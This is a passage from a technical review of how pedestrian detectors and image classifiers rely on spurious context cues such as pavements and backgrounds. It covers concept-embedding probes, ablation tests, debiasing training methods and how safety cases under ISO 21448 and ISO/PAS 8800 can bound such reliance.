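An earlier version of this method, Net2Vec, scored below 0.05 on parts of objects, a score that a classifier could match by marking every pixel in every image. *Verification of Size Invariance in DNN Activations using Concept Embeddings* (Schwalbe, 2021) made the method work for body parts, mainly by changing how the small classifier learns. Schwalbe tested two image classifiers and the detector Mask R-CNN on COCO photographs. Body parts were easiest to read from the later layers, and Mask R-CNN did clearly better than the two smaller networks. The directions for related parts were similar, with hand close to arm and foot close to leg, and the eye differed most from the rest.

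In *Enabling Verification of Deep Neural Networks in Perception Tasks*, Schwalbe, Wirth and Schmid (2022) compared Mask R-CNN with a smaller detector, EfficientDet D1. For each body part, the table shows the layer they used and the set IoU. Higher layer numbers are deeper in the network.

| Body part | Mask R-CNN, layer | Mask R-CNN, set IoU | EfficientDet, layer | EfficientDet, set IoU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
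| Eye | 3 | 0.42 | 5 | 0.30 |
| Leg | 3 | 0.26 | 5 | 0.25 |
| Arm | 4 | 0.25 | 6 | 0.24 |
| Ankle | 3 | 0.13 | 4 | 0.06 |
| Wrist | 4 | 0.12 | 6 | 0.07 |

The true masks were only approximate, which may partly explain the low scores. COCO marks joints as single points, so the researchers drew a circle at each point and lines between them, with a width of 5% of the person's height. On a person 200 pixels tall, an ankle is a circle 10 pixels wide. If each cell of the feature map covers 16 by 16 pixels, even a layer that locates the ankle perfectly cannot outline it. Choosing the best threshold for each body part also raised Mask R-CNN's ankle score from 0.13 to 0.21. The scores are more useful for comparing detectors than for deciding whether one of them represents ankles well enough.

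A detector might represent the legs of nearby and distant people differently, and one of those representations might be poor. To test this, Schwalbe estimated each person's full height from the distances between joints and sorted people into size groups. Classifiers trained on all sizes did about as well in each group as expected, given that small masks are scored more strictly. In the best layers, the directions learned from a single size group had a cosine similarity above 0.7 with the direction learned from all sizes, where 1 means identical. Training on only one size group sometimes lowered the score for that group. Schwalbe concluded that the networks use largely the same representation for all sizes.

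This result does not cover the pedestrians who are hardest to detect, because even people in the smallest group filled at least a fifth of the image's height. That would be about 205 pixels in a Cityscapes image, while the usual CityPersons score includes people as short as 50 pixels. The direction for the smallest group also differed most from the overall direction.

A classifier trained to find legs can itself learn a shortcut. If legs in the training photographs usually appear above grass or pavement, w may partly encode the ground. *On Background Bias of Post-Hoc Concept Embeddings in Computer Vision DNNs* (2025) tested for this across more than 50 concepts and seven networks by randomising the backgrounds. Net2Vec-type classifiers often captured the background, and some did worse on road scenes. Since Schwalbe's classifiers learned from everyday photographs, their scores may not carry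 over to streets. Randomising the backgrounds in their training images would make them more reliable, even with a method that takes little compute.

### Rules that connect body parts to people

Once developers have extracted a map of legs and arms from a layer, they can compare it with the detector's bounding boxes. Schwalbe and colleagues used the rule "heads and limbs belong to a person". If the map shows a leg that no box covers, the detector has probably missed a person.

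Both sides of the rule are uncertain, so the team used fuzzy logic, in which a statement can have any truth value from 0 to 1. Let q be the truth value of "this pixel shows a body part" and r that of "this pixel belongs to a detected person", which equals the confidence of the box around it. In one of the versions they tested, the truth of the rule and the strength of the alarm are:

rule = 1 − q + qr

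alarm = 1 − rule = q(1 − r)

For a clear leg (q = 0.9) without a confident box (r = 0.1), the alarm is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. With a confident box (r = 0.9), it drops to 0.09. To judge a whole image, the monitor averages the alarm over windows of 33 by 33 pixels and takes the highest average.

The team counted an image as faulty if the detector covered less than half of any window that lay on a person, so both missed people and boxes that were too small counted as faults. The best monitor for EfficientDet ranked a random faulty image above a random correct one about 70% of the time, and the best for Mask R-CNN did so 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Fuzzy logic raised these figures by only one to three percentage points over ordinary yes-or-no logic.

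Schwalbe and colleagues also report that the EfficientDet monitor could find at least 98% of faulty images with a precision of at least 60%. Judging from other scores in the paper, about 58% of the images were faulty for this detector, so an alarm on every image would have done almost as well, finding all of them with a precision of about 58%. The monitor was more useful in a cautious setting, where at least 95% of its alarms were correct but it found only about a tenth of the faulty images.

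In the images that broke the rule most clearly, EfficientDet missed people whose faces were slightly hidden, which may mean that it depends heavily on faces. Mask R-CNN drew boxes that were too small when something divided a person's body in two, and seemed to confuse features of people with those of animals and puppets. These observations come from looking at examples, so confirming each one would require a controlled edit.

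A second rule, "a person should have a body part", is closer to a test for shortcuts, because a detector that reports a person from context alone will break it. The monitor for this rule ranked a false box above a correct one at least 89% of the time. But false boxes of this kind made up only 1.6% of Mask R-CNN's detections and 0.03% of EfficientDet's, so most alarms were wrong. At the best threshold, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was about 0.25 for Mask R-CNN and 0.12 for EfficientDet.

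### A detector trained to recognise body parts

Developers can also make a detector learn body parts from the start. Feifel added body-part learning to a detector much like the simple one described at the beginning, in the dissertation *Inherent Interpretability for Safe Pedestrian Detection with Deep Neural Networks*, defended in December 2025.

The network learns one vector c for each of four concepts: head, torso, arm and leg. At every position of the feature map, it calculates the squared distance between the activations z and each concept vector:

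d = |z − c|²

The closer a position's activations are to a body part's vector, the higher the probability that the position shows that part. One added training term pulls the activations of leg pixels towards the leg vector, and another pushes the activations of the background and other body parts away from it. A person can inspect the resulting map of body parts. The system discards any pedestrian box that contains no body part.

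Feifel compared this design with a detector that also outlines body parts but has no concept vectors. Both were trained and tested on SynPeDS, the synthetic street dataset. The concept vectors raised one measure of the separation between clusters of activations from 0.52 to 0.85, on a scale from −1 to 1. However, this comparison favours the concept detector, because only it had learned to arrange its activations by distance. The two detectors outlined nearby body parts with almost equal accuracy, with an IoU of 90.0% without concept vectors and 91.0% with them.

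Detection hardly changed either. With one backbone, the log-average miss rate for clearly visible people within 24 metres fell from 3.76% to 3.45%. With the other, it fell from 4.69% to 4.68%, and for people between 24 and 48 metres away it rose slightly. The dissertation describes the concept detector as better on every detection measure, but this is true for only one of the two backbones.

The differences were larger when detectors trained on synthetic images had to work on real ones. Feifel also adapted the concept detector to real streets without using labels for the real training images:

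1. Train the detector on labelled SynPeDS images.
2. Freeze a copy of it and run the copy on unlabelled Cityscapes images.
3. Keep its confident boxes and body-part pixels as if they were correct labels, and ignore the uncertain ones.
4. Continue training on the synthetic labels and these automatic labels together. The final detector uses a running average of the weights.

The table shows results on real Cityscapes images. The miss rates are log averages for clearly visible pedestrians, and the last two columns give the IoU for body parts.

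| Detector and training images | Miss rate, up to 24 m | Miss rate, 24 to 48 m | Body parts, up to 24 m | Body parts, 24 to 48 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No concept vectors, synthetic | 19.8% | 25.8% | 47.9% | 31.1% |
| Concept vectors, synthetic | 17.4% | 25.7% | 60.1% | 40.6% |
| Concept vectors, synthetic and unlabelled real | 8.3% | 14.8% | 66.7% | 48.8% |
| No concept vectors, labelled real | 3.0% | 5.7% | 74.9% | 55.9% |

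Adapting the detector to unlabelled real images halved its miss rate for nearby, clearly visible people whom a car travelling at 30 km/h could hit. It still missed almost three times as many of them as a detector trained on labelled real images. The improvement does not show that concept vectors help adaptation, because Feifel did not apply the same adaptation to the detector without them. Feifel also used real labels to choose which saved version of each detector to keep, scoring the versions on the labelled Cityscapes validation images, and reported the final results on those same images.

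The first two rows are the fairest test of the concept vectors. For people between 24 and 48 metres away, the vectors made the network much better at locating body parts, raising the IoU by 9.5 points, but lowered the miss rate by only 0.1 points. On a second measure, which counts only false alarms unrelated to any pedestrian, the miss rate for this group fell by about 2 points.

### Why a readable concept may go unused

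The design of Feifel's detector helps explain this. The network predicts boxes and recognises body parts in separate branches that start from the same feature map, so the box predictions don't have to use legs or heads. The only direct connection is the final rule, which can delete a box without body parts but cannot add one for a pedestrian the detector has missed.

In an earlier design from the same dissertation, the network predicts each pedestrian's centre from the distance to four learned vectors, so these vectors affect the output. But they do not stand for named concepts, and Feifel found it hard to tell from the matching pedestrians what distinguished one vector from another. The later design has the opposite problem, because people can interpret its concepts but the detector may not use them.

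A concept that affects a model's output can still be based on the wrong evidence. *What Truly Grounds a Concept?* (2026) studied image classifiers that first predict concepts and then use them to choose a class. When training left out the terms that tied each concept to its image region, a score for basing concepts on the correct regions fell by 35 to 81 points, while accuracy changed little.

### Removing a concept to see whether it matters

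To test whether a detector uses a concept, researchers can delete its direction from the activations and let the remaining layers run as usual:

a′ = a − (a · w) w / |w|²

In the earlier example, a · w = 4 and |w|² = 4, so a′ = (3, 1, 1, 1) − (1, −1, 1, 1) = (2, 2, 0, 0). This makes a′ · w = 0, and the probability of a leg drops from 0.73 to σ(−3) = 0.05. Researchers would make this change at every position and count how many more pedestrians the detector misses.

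Like edits to images, this test needs a control. In *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025), removing one direction from a single layer of a language model also destroyed its performance on classes that the edit should not have affected. The usual control removes a random direction, but this often changes the activations too little. In a layer with 256 channels, a random direction accounts for only about 0.4% of the activations' squared length on average, and the concept direction may account for far more. A fairer control subtracts a vector that has the same length as the removed one but points in a random direction.

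Suppose a detector misses 80 of 1,000 pedestrians normally, 140 when the leg direction is removed, and between 82 and 95 in a hundred runs that each remove a random direction instead. The detector then very probably uses what the leg direction encodes. If it misses only 90 without the leg direction, which is within the random range, the test has found no effect, but this does not prove that the detector ignores legs. It may recognise the same people by their heads, or information about legs may reach the output through another layer.

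Removing w can also fail because the direction that best reads a concept may differ from the direction in which the network stores it. *Learning Encoding-Decoding Direction Pairs to Unveil Concepts of Influence* (2025) distinguishes the two. Suppose a layer has two channels, a leg adds (1, 0) to the activations, and the brightness of the scene adds the same amount to both channels. Subtracting the second channel from the first reads legs best because it cancels the brightness, so w = (1, −1). At a position with a leg and a brightness of 2, the activations are (3, 2). Removing w gives (2.5, 2.5), but without the leg they would have been (2, 2). A later layer that adds the two channels gets 5 both before and after the removal, so the leg still has its full effect there. Subtracting the storage direction (1, 0) gives the correct result. Researchers should therefore try both directions and check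 that a newly trained classifier can no longer find legs in the edited activations.

No published study appears to have run this test on a pedestrian detector with a random direction as a control. Schwalbe left testing whether outputs depend on the concepts to future work. Feifel measured how well the concepts separate and how well the detector performs, but did not remove any concepts. The closest result for detectors is the experiment in which switching off channels that respond to dogs lowered the score for a frisbee.

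Removing the "crosswalk" or "pavement" direction would be more useful for finding shortcuts than removing the "leg" direction. A detector that misses many more people without the leg direction uses legs, but it may also rely on the pavement. If removing the pavement direction causes many more misses than the control, the detector depends on context, which researchers can confirm by editing the pavement in real images.

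### Discovering bias concepts without labels

Researchers can remove the concept "pavement" only if they already suspect that the model relies on it. In *Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail*, Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues (2026) searched for such concepts using only each image's class label, with no labels for backgrounds or other possible biases. They tested the method on image classifiers, not detectors.

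The method first cuts images into patches and breaks the patches' activations down into a small number of recurring patterns, which serve as the concepts. It then takes images that the classifier got wrong and calculates how the activations would have to change to move the answer towards the correct one. A waterbird on land still looks like a waterbird, so what the classifier lacks is probably the water. If the correction tends to add a concept to the missed members of a class and remove it from images wrongly assigned to that class, the concept is suspicious. Its score is:

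S = ½ (net share of missed images that gain it + net share of false alarms that lose it)

For example, a concept that appears in 60% of the corrected misses and disappears from 70% of the corrected false alarms scores 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treated any concept that scored above 0.55 as a bias.

They then suppressed these concepts while the classifier ran, and suppressed the same number of random concepts as a control. The table shows each classifier's accuracy on the group of images where it did worst. The Waterbirds groups combine bird type and background. The CelebA groups combine hair colour and gender, in a set of celebrity portraits where the task is to recognise blond hair.

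| Dataset | Unchanged | Suspicious concepts suppressed | Random concepts suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 45.9% | 63.8% | 43.7% |
| CelebA | 43.4% | 53.8% | 45.4% |

The Waterbirds result is good evidence that the classifier used the concepts the method had found. The CelebA result is weaker evidence, because random suppression gave very uneven results and the suspicious concepts mostly concerned the shape and length of hair rather than gender. The team also set the 0.55 threshold with the help of datasets whose biases they already knew.

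The equivalent for a detector would be to take the activations at the location of an annotated pedestrian it missed, and see which added concepts correct the miss. If pavement is often one of them, the detector probably relies on it. But the method needs enough errors, and if nearly everyone in the test images is on the pavement, there will be few missed pedestrians off it.

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, avoid this limitation by examining a classifier's weights instead of its errors. They use a model that represents words and pictures in the same space, set each class's initial weights to the embedding of its name, and check which unrelated concepts the weights move towards during training. The weights for "fire truck" moved towards "firemen". The classifier correctly labelled all 1,000 generated pictures of a peafowl, but when the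 prompt also included firemen, it answered "fire truck" 93.4% of the time. The generator may have drawn a fire truck in some of these pictures, which would make the answer partly correct. The method also requires the shared space of words and pictures, which an ordinary pedestrian detector lacks.

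## Training methods that reduce shortcut reliance

Once developers have found a shortcut, they can change the training data so that the spurious feature no longer predicts the label, for example by repainting the images to vary their textures. They can also change the network so that it gives the feature less weight. Most of the evidence on these methods comes from image classifiers. Of the methods in this table, only Cauvis has results from driving detectors.

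| Method | What it changes | Where researchers tested it |
|---|---|---|
| Training on ContextShift edits | Data | Detector, everyday photographs |
| Object removal | Data and loss | Classifiers and segmentation networks, general photographs |
| Automated Background Swapping | Data | Classifiers, images of birds, dogs and vehicles |
| Cauvis | Network | Detectors, driving images |
| Separate recognition of object and context | Steps after training | Classifiers, general photographs |

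### Adding images with altered context

Zlotnikov and colleagues used the edits from their ContextShift benchmark for training as well as testing. They trained YOLO26M on COCO's 118,000 training photographs plus about 11,000 edited copies. Each run used one kind of edit, such as a new real background, an artificial background, or a rotated or resized object, and a baseline run used no edited copies.

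On 990 ordinary photographs, all eight versions missed fewer objects than the baseline. Misses fell from about 122 to 100 with new real backgrounds, to 96 with shrunken objects and to 95 with noise as the background. Shrinking an object doesn't change the scene around it, so the improvement may come from extra variety rather than less reliance on context. All eight comparisons also use the same baseline run, so if that run did unusually badly by chance, every version would look good.

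The AP figures for these photographs add little because, for every version, AP and misses per image sum to exactly 1 (0.877 and 0.123 for the baseline). AP here therefore seems to be the share of objects found, with no penalty for false alarms. The eight versions returned 22% to 36% more boxes than the baseline, far more than the newly found objects can explain. Some of the extra boxes may surround real objects left out of the count, and others may be false alarms.

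The team also tested whether training on one kind of edit helps with other kinds. They measured the share of its AP that each version kept under five kinds of edit, leaving out the kind it had trained on. They report that training with new real backgrounds raised the average share by 11.3 points. However, they averaged the baseline over all five edits, including background swaps, where it kept only 35% of its AP, and averaged the trained version over only the four easier edits. The last column of this table uses those four edits for both.

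| Edit used in training | Published gain on the other edits | Gain over the same four edits |
|---|---|---|
| New real background | +11.3 points | +0.7 |
| Rotation | +4.7 | +0.4 |
| Shrinking | −2.6 | −1.4 |
| Moving | −4.0 | +1.4 |
| Enlarging | −7.5 | +0.8 |

Training on one kind of edit did almost nothing for the others, though it sometimes helped a lot with the same kind. Training on rotated objects raised the share of AP kept under rotation from 59% to 82%. Training on new real backgrounds raised the share kept under that edit only from 35% to 39%, so most of the loss remained.

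This kind of training takes little compute. It adds 9% more images, and each run took 18 to 24 hours on one graphics processor. However, swapping a background requires the object's outline, which many driving datasets lack.

### Removing objects from the training images

In 2018, Shetty and colleagues also trained networks on their edited photographs, each with one object erased. The other objects kept their labels, so the networks had to recognise them without the object that usually appears alongside them.

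For classifiers, they also tried adding a penalty to the loss, the error that training minimises. The penalty applies when an object's class scores higher in an image without the object than in one with the object but without a companion:

penalty = max(0, score without the object − lowest score with the object but without one companion)

In an example from Shetty and colleagues' poster, an ordinary classifier gave "keyboard" a score of 4.67 when only the monitor was visible and 1.99 when only the keyboard was. The penalty would be 4.67 − 1.99 = 2.68. A classifier trained with the penalty gave scores of 1.39 and 3.40, so the penalty is zero because the score is higher when only the keyboard is visible.

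Training on edited images alone reduced the classifier's failure rate on this comparison from 34% to 32%, and adding the penalty reduced it to 25%. UnRel, a set of unedited photographs showing objects in unusual situations, is a fairer test. AP on UnRel rose from 0.50 to 0.54 with edited images alone but only to 0.52 with the penalty, although this order reversed when the team trained only on photographs with several objects. Neither method lowered AP on ordinary COCO images.

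For segmentation, the best version mostly erased classes that were already easy for the network. After this training, erasing a car affected the pavement's segmentation in 14% of cases instead of 22%. Segmentation also improved on real images without cars, with IoU rising from 0.68 to 0.72 for road and from 0.40 to 0.46 for pavement. In images with cars, IoU for pavement fell from 0.67 to 0.65. The network seems to have lost a little accuracy where the car had been a useful cue.

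### Swapping every background automatically

Roder and Schweighofer (2026), in *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds*, built training sets in which the background carries almost no information about the class. They evaluated the result by worst-group accuracy, which is the accuracy on the combination of class and background where the model does worst.

The Waterbirds training set has 3,498 landbirds on land and 1,057 waterbirds on water, but only 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on it had an overall accuracy of 93.6% but a worst-group accuracy of 74.9%.

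The method does not need an exact outline of every object:

1. Divide a few hundred training images into a 16 by 16 grid, and mark the cells that contain the object.
2. Train a small network to predict these cells, and run it on the rest of the training images.
3. Cut out each object, and fill the hole in the background by inpainting.
4. Rotate, resize and move the object, then paste it onto a randomly chosen background.
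5. Train the classifier on these new images.

Step 2 uses a strict threshold to keep scenery out of the cut-out object and a looser one to remove every trace of the object from the background. Labels that cut off parts of the bird did much more harm than labels that included some scenery. The quality of the inpainting mattered less, and filling the hole with the image's average colour lowered the score by only about 2 points.

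For Waterbirds, one person labelled 287 images in just over four hours, about 50 seconds per image. For the other datasets, the researchers imitated hand labelling by converting outlines from SAM3, a general segmentation network, into coarse cells.

On Waterbirds, swapping backgrounds helped most when Roder and Schweighofer removed both rare groups from the training data. It raised worst-group accuracy to 92.2%, from 33.4% with ordinary training. Group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group is doing worst, reached only 27.6% because it cannot give weight to a group with no images. Driving data can have the same gap, for example if no training image shows a wheelchair user on the carriageway.

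**Spurious Vehicles.** The researchers also made a benchmark of 4,096 generated images of sedans, minivans, SUVs and pickup trucks in urban, highway, rural and off-road settings. In the training images, two of the classes appear only in one pair of settings, and the other two classes appear only in the other pair. The test images swap the pairs, so a classifier that uses the setting to rule out two classes will always rule out the correct one.

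| Training method | Worst-group accuracy | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 9.5% | 37.9% |
| Group DRO | 4.8% | 36.9% |
| Swapped backgrounds, predicted cells | 87.2% | 95.3% |
| Swapped backgrounds, exact outlines | 90.1% | 96.3% |

Guessing would give 25%, so the setting misled the ordinary classifier in its worst group. The improvement is very large, but the test suits the method because pasting each vehicle onto backgrounds from the whole training set creates the same combinations of vehicle and setting that the test contains. Roder and Schweighofer did not test other kinds of shortcut, and they warn that the method does not address texture or other spurious features of the object itself.

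Using it for detection would bring back the problem of pasted edges, which reveal where an object is even when they do not reveal its class. Developers would need to vary the edges and paste in unlabeled distractors, as with the pasted kitchen products.

### Planted colours and causal prompts

In *Towards Single-Source Domain Generalized Object Detection via Causal Visual Prompts*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2025) give the clearest demonstration of a colour shortcut in a driving detector. They cropped street images around buses and trucks and made four training sets, in which 75%, 80%, 85% or 90% of the trucks were white. The share of white buses presumably fell as the share of white trucks rose, but the paper's description of the bus colours is unclear.

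The detector's score for trucks rose by 4.2% from the weakest setting to the strongest on test images with the same colour bias, but fell by 21% on the original test images. The worse detector would therefore have scored higher on a benchmark drawn from the biased data. The original images are also unbalanced by colour, because most of their buses and trucks are white. Separate results for white and non-white trucks would show more directly whether colour caused the errors.

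The team's remedy, Cauvis, leaves a large pretrained backbone unchanged and trains small modules inside each of its layers. The backbone is DINOv2, which learned from images without labels. Each module has two parts:

- **Prompts.** About 100 learned vectors interact with the image features through cross-attention, which calculates how strongly each feature should draw on each vector.
- **An adapter with two branches.** One branch rescales the result. The other separates the features into spatial frequencies and keeps the high ones, which carry edges and fine detail, while dropping broad areas of colour.

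Li and colleagues justify the prompts with back-door adjustment, a formula from causal statistics. With colour as the spurious feature, it reads:

P(truck | do(shape)) = Σ P(truck | shape, colour) × P(colour)

The sum runs over all colours. Suppose 60% of all vehicles are white, and a model gives a certain shape a 90% probability of being a truck if it is white and 30% if it is not. The adjusted probability is 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.3 × 0.4 = 66%, whatever the colour of the vehicle in the image.

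The argument that cross-attention performs this adjustment is weak because it assumes that the strongest patterns in the attention weights come from real properties of the object and the weak ones from spurious features. That assumption fails when a shortcut is strong. The paper also contradicts itself, since the main text keeps high frequencies and an appendix describes them as noise to be removed. Keeping them could increase reliance on texture.

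The experiments trained detectors on clear daytime images and tested them in other conditions. This table gives AP for one transformer detector.

| Test images | Ordinary backbone | DINOv2 | DINOv2 with Cauvis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 54.5 | 66.9 | 73.7 |
| Fog by day | 35.2 | 50.5 | 56.5 |
| Rain at dusk | 29.8 | 57.0 | 64.6 |
| Clear night | 37.4 | 54.8 | 61.2 |
| Rain at night | 14.1 | 42.1 | 47.6 |
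| Average | 34.2 | 54.3 | 60.7 |

The backbone contributed 20.1 points of the 26.5-point rise in the average, and Cauvis contributed 6.4. In another comparison in the paper, the unchanged DINOv2 backbone averages 57.5, which would reduce Cauvis's contribution to 3.2 points. The headline gains of up to 31.4 points are over earlier methods that did not use DINOv2. Changing the backbone alone provides most of the benefit, but it requires running a much bigger network in the car.

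On artificially damaged Cityscapes images, adding Cauvis to a Faster R-CNN with DINOv2 raised AP from 29.3 to 35.6. AP on clean images also rose, from 44.0 to 54.6. AP on damaged images was 67% of clean AP without Cauvis and 65% with it, so the detector improved overall but did not become more robust in relative terms.

Weather and image damage test Cauvis on changes it never saw in training, but they alter contrast, sharpness and colour at once, so a higher score does not show that the detector stopped using a shortcut. The obvious test is to train Cauvis on the planted colours and see whether the 21% fall shrinks, but the main experiments do not include it. The paper does include one example of a white bus that Cauvis labels correctly and the compared methods label as a truck.

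### Recognising the object and its context separately

A network can also keep context available without letting it override the object. Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2025), in *Robust Context-Aware Object Recognition*, do this mostly after training:

1. A general detector, OWLv2, proposes boxes and gives each an objectness score w.
2. A classifier labels each cropped box with a confidence p, and the method keeps the crop with the highest w × p.
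3. The classifier also labels the whole image, with a confidence p_full.
4. The crop's label wins if w × p is greater than w_max × p_full, where w_max is the highest objectness score in the image. Otherwise the whole image's label wins.

With a single box, the crop and the whole image have the same objectness score, so the method chooses the label with the higher confidence. In one example, the crop of a car was labeled "plug" (46%) and the whole image "car" (80%), so the method answered "car". In another, the whole image was labeled "tennis ball" (89%) and the crop "apple" (99%), so the method correctly answered "apple".

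The table shows a ConvNeXt classifier's accuracy in per cent. Hard ImageNet contains classes with a strong link between object and background. ObjectNet shows household objects in unusual places and from unusual angles, and ImageNet-A contains photographs that classifiers tend to get wrong.

| Test set | Whole image | Crop only | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 82.4 | 82.2 | 83.4 |
| Hard ImageNet | 81.3 | 76.4 | 81.3 |
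| ObjectNet | 25.7 | 39.3 | 37.9 |
| ImageNet-A | 10.4 | 30.0 | 25.6 |

Combining the two labels recovered the accuracy that cropping lost on Hard ImageNet and kept most of the accuracy it gained elsewhere. ObjectNet and ImageNet-A were not built around one kind of background, so they are closer than Spurious Vehicles to a test of unfamiliar shortcuts. But cropping also enlarges the object. Cropping to the centre of the image raised accuracy on ObjectNet to 37.5%, so most of the gain there can be achieved without separating the object from its context. On ImageNet-A, the centre crop reached only 13.8%.

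Choosing the more confident answer is the weak point, because a classifier can be very confident in an answer based on a shortcut. On Spawrious, a set of generated dog images whose backgrounds change between training and testing, a classifier fine-tuned on crops scored 94.3%. Adding the whole image lowered this to 83.0%.

This approach would be hard to transfer to pedestrian detection because one network must find the object before another identifies it. ContextShift suggests that an unfamiliar scene often prevents a detector from placing a correct box at all, and the second network cannot identify a pedestrian who has no box. It could help reject false boxes, but it would have to run on every candidate box.

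### Measures from KI Absicherung

The German project KI Absicherung chose pedestrian detection as its example for making AI in cars demonstrably safe. According to fortiss' *KI Absicherung*, the project aimed for a complete chain of argument and process for one AI function. *Methods for the Safety Assurance of Perception DNNs in AD* (Schwalbe, 2023) includes data generation, training, testing and improvement in the process that supports the safety argument.

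Fraunhofer's *Reliable detection of pedestrians in road traffic* recommends restricting the conditions in which the detector operates, filling gaps in the training data with synthetic images, and testing on rare and difficult cases. Suggested restrictions include limiting detection to pedestrians who are 50 to 250 cm tall, 3 to 50 m away, and less than half hidden. The article proposes no method specifically for reducing context or background shortcuts, and it reports no measured effects.

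The suggested restrictions would not catch such a shortcut. An adult standing in full view on the carriageway 20 m away satisfies all three, but a detector that relies on pavements could still miss that person. Synthetic images could help more if developers place people where real recordings rarely show them. If the simulator puts nearly everyone on the pavement, the extra images reinforce the shortcut.

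The closest measured effect comes from Feifel's detector with body-part concepts, trained on the project's SynPeDS images. It had a slightly lower miss rate for nearby people on real streets than a detector without the concepts. However, Feifel did not vary the background, so the improvement may have come from something other than less reliance on context.

### The cost of removing context

Context helps most with small, distant or partly hidden pedestrians, so a detector that ignores its surroundings may miss more of them.

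None of the training studies reports recall for pedestrians by size and visibility, so the size of this loss is unknown. The classifier results give a rough idea of how much it can vary. On Hard ImageNet, using only the crop lowered accuracy by 4.9 points for ConvNeXt and by 17.1 points for SigLIP2, a model trained on images and text. Janouskova and colleagues attribute much of this drop to badly placed crops. When they used the correct label to help locate the object, the combined method did better than the whole image. The drop therefore overstates the value of context, though a detector working on distant pedestrians would also place some boxes badly.

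A real improvement can look like a failure, as an invented example shows. A test set contains 1,000 pedestrians, of whom 50 are on the carriageway and 200 are small or half hidden on the pavement. After new training, the detector finds 10 more people on the carriageway, raising recall there from 60% to 80%, but misses 20 more in the small or half-hidden group, lowering recall from 75% to 65%. Overall recall falls by one point, so a developer who looked only at that figure would reject the change.

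Whether to accept it depends on how far away the 20 people are and how visible they are. A car approaching someone 45 m away will take many more images before it gets close, and the detector may find the person in one of them. A child half hidden behind a parked car 10 m away may step out before the detector can find them in a later image. Developers therefore need separate miss rates for nearby and distant people, and for partly hidden and fully visible ones.

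The share of training images that are altered probably affects this balance. Roder and Schweighofer recomposed every training image, so the background was of little use to the classifier as a cue. In ContextShift, only about one training image in twelve was edited, so context remained a useful cue in the rest and the detector still depended on it. A share between these extremes might reduce the misses on the carriageway while still letting context help somewhat in detecting hidden people.

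To find that share, developers could train the same detector with swapped backgrounds in none of the images, then in 10%, 25%, 50% and 100% of them. Each setting needs several runs, because two runs on identical data can differ by more than the effect being measured. Feifel and colleagues compared 44 pedestrian detectors in this way, training each of four backbones eleven times. The runs should also include a shortcut that the swaps do not target, such as a planted clothing colour, because a network that can no longer use the pavement may learn to use the next easiest cue.

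## Arguing in a safety case that a detector does not rely on spurious cues

Manufacturers need a safety argument to obtain type approval for automated vehicles under international regulation, according to *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025). This argument is usually a safety case. The standard definition of a safety case, quoted in *Landscape of AI safety concerns* (2024), requires explicit assumptions as well as claims, reasoning and evidence. Assumptions matter a great deal when arguing that a detector does not rely on shortcuts, because any list of tests assumes that the developers thought of the right cues.

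Tests can support the claim that a detector loses few detections when certain named cues are changed under stated conditions, but no set of tests can support the broader claim that it does not rely on spurious cues.

### What the standards require

ISO 21448 deals with hazards that arise from functional insufficiencies. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (Borg, Henriksson and colleagues, 2022) describes its process as a loop in which developers identify hazards and their triggering conditions, test the system in known hazardous scenarios, and then look for unknown ones. If the remaining risk is too high, they change the system and start again. Abrecht and colleagues point to clause 11, which requires developers to validate that the risk from unknown scenarios is acceptable, and clause 13, which requires them to monitor the system after its release. Shortcuts that developers have found therefore belong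 with the known scenarios, and these two clauses cover the rest.

ISO/PAS 8800, *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), supplements this standard for systems that use AI. It covers unsafe vehicle behaviour caused by, among other things, output insufficiencies of AI components, such as a missing bounding box around a pedestrian. ISO marked it for revision in February 2026. According to *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features* (2026), developers should derive their safety requirements partly from a definition of the possible inputs and partly from insufficiencies they discover in operation. A shortcut discovered on the road should therefore lead to a new requirement.

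Developers still have to decide how many pedestrians a detector may miss when no pavement is visible. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) points out that ISO/PAS 8800 assumes someone has already converted the acceptable risk for the whole vehicle into error rates for the AI component. Borg and colleagues add that developers must work out how to collect the evidence and argue that it is sufficient.

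### Properties that nobody specified

Abrecht and colleagues at Bosch describe fourteen "safety concerns", which are sources of functional insufficiencies in neural networks. In the pavement example, the concern is biased training data, which makes the detector depend on the pavement.

Reliance on spurious cues is hard to rule out, partly because developers don't specify a network's properties. These emerge from training, so biased data can produce a dependence that no test was designed to find. Two networks can also have the same benchmark score but completely different weaknesses. And because people can't tell from a network how it reached a result, most evaluation is limited to statistical tests that treat it as a black box.

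The Bosch team therefore wants evidence beyond an average score. It wants developers to test specific groups and difficult conditions separately, and to give more weight to errors that matter for driving. It also wants them to avoid splitting nearly identical frames from one video between the training and test sets, because a network that has seen one frame will probably do well on the next. The team deliberately describes problems and leaves the remedies to individual projects, so its paper does not contain a finished safety argument.

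### A bounded argument

An argument for an invented pedestrian detector could have seven steps:

1. **Claim.** When any cue on a list changes, the detector loses fewer than 1 in 1,000 of the pedestrians it would otherwise find.
2. **Operating conditions.** The claim covers dry city streets in daylight, speeds up to 30 km/h, and people within 22 m who are at least 65% visible.
3. **Candidate cues.** The list includes pavements, crosswalks, parked cars, clothing, reflective strips and position in the image. Developers record where each cue came from and why they left others out.
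4. **Tests.** Each cue gets its own paired edit test, with a control edit that leaves the cue in place.
5. **Limit.** The detector passes if the 95% upper bound on lost detections is no higher than 0.1%. Developers set this limit before they run the tests.
6. **Mitigation.** If the detector fails, developers change the training data, the network or the operating conditions, and repeat the test on new photographs.
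7. **Monitoring.** Cars in use record suspected misses. Any new cue that these reveal goes back to step 3.

Developers can make the claim true but useless by narrowing the operating conditions. A detector that misses people on the carriageway would pass if the developers excluded them from those conditions.

The limit should apply to the people affected when the cue is missing. Suppose 5% of pedestrians are on the carriageway rather than the pavement, and the detector misses 2% of them for that reason. This adds only 0.05 × 2% = 0.1 percentage points to the overall miss rate, but it adds 2 percentage points, twenty times as much, to the miss rate for people on the carriageway.

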